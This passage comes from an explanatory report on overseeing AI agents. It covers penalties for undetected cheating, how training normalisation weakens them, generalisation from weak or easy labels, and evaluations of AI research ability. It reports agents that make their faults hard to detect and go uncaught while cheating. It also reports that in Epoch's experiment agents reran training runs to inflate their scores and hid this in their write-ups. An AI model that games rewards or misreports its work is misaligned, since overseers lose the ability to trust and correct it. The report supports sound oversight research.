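Even when f, the rate of false accusations, is small enough, it lowers the expected reward for honest work. With a penalty of 1,000 and one false accusation per 2,000 honest actions, the expected reward for an honest action is about 0.5 instead of 1. An agent that could get 0.6 for a safe but useless answer would give that answer instead.

Saunders gives an example of how the risk of a false accusation can distort an agent's choices. An agent must write a critical essay on either Shakespeare or an obscure blog post, and it hasn't had time to read every book in the library. Many of those books are about Shakespeare, so an essay on him is more likely to resemble one of them by accident and look copied. The agent will prefer the blog post even if the user would learn far more from an essay on Shakespeare. It also gains by working in ways that make any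 fault harder to find, which is the opposite of what the overseer wants.

Part of this distortion disappears if the overseer knows p, the chance of detecting each fault, and sets the penalty for that fault at C/p, where C is a fixed number. A fault with a 1 in 10 chance of detection then carries a penalty of 10C when caught, and one with a 1 in 1,000 chance carries 1,000C, so the expected penalty for either is C. The agent no longer gains by making its faults harder to find. Saunders accepts that the overseer can't realistically be expected to know p exactly, and suggests using a low estimate, which still deters faults the agent knows about but removes only some of the distortion.

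The overseer could look for faults it hasn't thought of by inspecting random parts of the agent's memory, or even by reading random strings of text as possible hints. Nearly all the strings would be gibberish, but Saunders warns that some might persuade the overseer that every safe action is forbidden, which would make false accusations more common.

The rule also assumes that the agent understands the penalty. An agent that learns only from experience has to receive the penalty to learn about it. If an agent cheats 200 times during training and the overseer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching each cheat, the chance that the overseer catches none of them is 82%. In that case, the agent learns that cheating reliably earns 1.

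When the overseer catches a cheat, common training methods may shrink the penalty. In its standard form, group relative policy optimization subtracts the group's average from each score, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If 15 of 16 attempts score 1 and the other is a caught cheat, the cheat counts as −3.87 whether the penalty was 10 or a million, because a larger penalty also spreads the scores out more. In the hundreds of groups where the overseer catches nothing, cheats still score higher than honest attempts that failed. A capped penalty applied to one in 1,000 cheats may not outweigh those gains.

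### Training on easier work

Developers who can't score hard work accurately can still train a model on a close substitute for accurate scores. One option is weak-to-strong generalization, described earlier, where the model learns from a weaker model's labels. Another is easy-to-hard generalization, where the model learns from correct labels on easy problems and then works on hard ones. Both would help with oversight, since people can judge easy work well but judge hard work badly.

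Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) ran the best-known early experiments, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They measured success by how much of the gap between the two models the student recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

The ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80%, and the strong model reaches 75% when it trains on the supervisor's labels, then it has recovered three-quarters of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, simple training recovered about half the gap. Encouraging GPT-4 to keep its own answer when it confidently disagreed with the supervisor raised this to nearly 80%.

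The same approach typically recovered only about a tenth of the gap when learning which chatbot replies people prefer. That task is closer to what an overseer needs than a quiz with fixed answers is. The student can also learn its supervisor's predictable mistakes, as agents did with the patterned checkers described earlier.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model using human labels on only the easier problems in a set of competition mathematics questions. They then used it to score attempts at harder problems that had no labels. A small model trained this way solved 34.0% of a standard test that included problems of every difficulty. The reward model could recognise good steps in problems harder than any it was trained on, presumably because hard algebra problems use many of the same steps as easy ones.

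In these early experiments, the researchers had the correct answers to the hard problems, so they could measure how much carried over. Newer work has mostly helped to explain when transfer happens. Yao and colleagues, discussed earlier, found that it depends on what the model has already learned in pre-training. Developers still can't measure transfer when they don't have the correct answers.

### How much has carried over by late 2026?

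Leading agents now train extensively on mathematics and code, where programs can score the answers. If this skill transfers well, the agents should also be good at research that requires judgment.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long it takes a person. In November 2026, METR extended its tests of the abilities that matter for AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities were still growing exponentially.

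The open-ended tasks produced weaker results. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These results fit the low scores on TASTE, the test of judging research proposals described earlier. Designing an evaluation requires many of the skills that agents practise when they write code, but it also requires a sense of what is worth measuring, which coding practice evidently doesn't develop enough.

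METR's (2026) assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 shows a similar split for a single model. METR called the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, based mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. METR thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

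In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe how Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested whether agents could invent a training method. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time on graphics processors, without internet access, to improve on a strong existing method. It compared their results with self-distillation policy optimization, a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper that introduced this technique.

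GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's figure would be 35% on a more generous count, but its method slowed training, and the 15% figure compares the methods after similar amounts of time. The part of Sol's method that worked seems to have come from older methods that Sol had access to.

The task had a numerical score, so a lack of checkability can't fully explain this failure. The agents could measure whether an idea worked, but each measurement took a long training run, so they had to choose which ideas to test. The newer GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the paper in training and still did not fully solve the task, so carrying out an idea was part of the difficulty, along with coming up with one.

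The agents also gave misleading accounts of their work. When they got stuck, both reran nearly identical training runs and kept the best results. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will look about 1.5 points better than the method is. The transcripts show that both agents knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up and Sol didn't mention them, so Epoch's researchers had to check every result themselves. An overseer who had only the write-ups would have rewarded both agents for progress they hadn't made.

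In August 2026, agents did much better at a research task with clearer targets. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

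This is real alignment research, and it shows that agents can do some of it well when somebody has already turned the problem into a measurement. It is weaker evidence that their skill transfers to tasks without such a measure, since the agents could test each idea against the one they had. An agent that lowers a deception score may have made the model more honest, or it may have reduced only the kinds of deception the test covers. Telling which happened takes the sort of judgment that METR's open-ended tasks were meant to measure.

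### Will the gap last?

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. One reason to expect such a gap to last is that reinforcement learning improves agents fastest where a program can score thousands of attempts, so each round of training helps most with the tasks agents already do better. Training has no comparable supply of rewards for tasks where success is hard to define or takes years to confirm.

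Figures from inside AI companies partly support this view. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's time horizon with the length of real tasks that agents complete at work. At an 80% success rate, the forecasts were 33 times too long for OpenAI's tasks and 41 times too long for Google's, and the gap at OpenAI had widened between June and October. But everyday work is messier than a benchmark in many ways, and being hard to check is only one of them.

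Other results suggest that the gap is closing. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Presumably, a design can clear that bar and still not be useful to METR's staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models scored 65% on average on tasks from Epoch's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, marked by the standards Epoch applies to people. In an earlier, smaller attempt by one Epoch researcher, AI failed every task.

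OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents its researchers use are taking on more complex work and succeeding more often. People still judge which ideas and results to pursue, which is the part of the job that is hardest to check.

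The two readings are compatible over a short period, because performance on open-ended tasks can rise every year while performance on verifiable tasks rises faster. For an overseer, the size of the gap matters less than whether agents become reliable at open-ended work, and a year or two of ratings can't show that. People who struggle to reward such work also struggle to measure it, and Matt Putz, who worked on METR's tests, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

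Checkability may not explain where agents do well. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a post on LessWrong, looked for simple, measurable features of tasks that would explain the pattern and found little or no support for any, though it attributes this mostly to the limits of its method and data. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures showing that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. Such software is fairly easy to test and time. Agents may do badly at it because the code is intricate or because they have had little practice on anything similar.

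Agents may also improve on open-ended tasks because developers train them on rubric scores for essays and research reports, rather than because skills transfer from tasks with reliable checks. If that is why evaluation designs are getting better, the agents may have learned to write designs that satisfy a judge, even when those designs have flaws the judge overlooks. To separate the two explanations, a developer could train one copy of a model only on tasks with reliable checks and another on rubric scores as well, then have experts compare their open-ended work without knowing which copy produced it.

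Even if an agent's skills transfer well to tasks that no one can check, its honesty might not. In Epoch's experiment, both agents had the knowledge an honest researcher would need, but they used it to raise their scores. An agent that became excellent at designing evaluations or judging research would be a valuable overseer if it reported its findings honestly. But developers who had trained it only on checkable work would be relying on its honesty to carry over to cases where they couldn't catch a lie.
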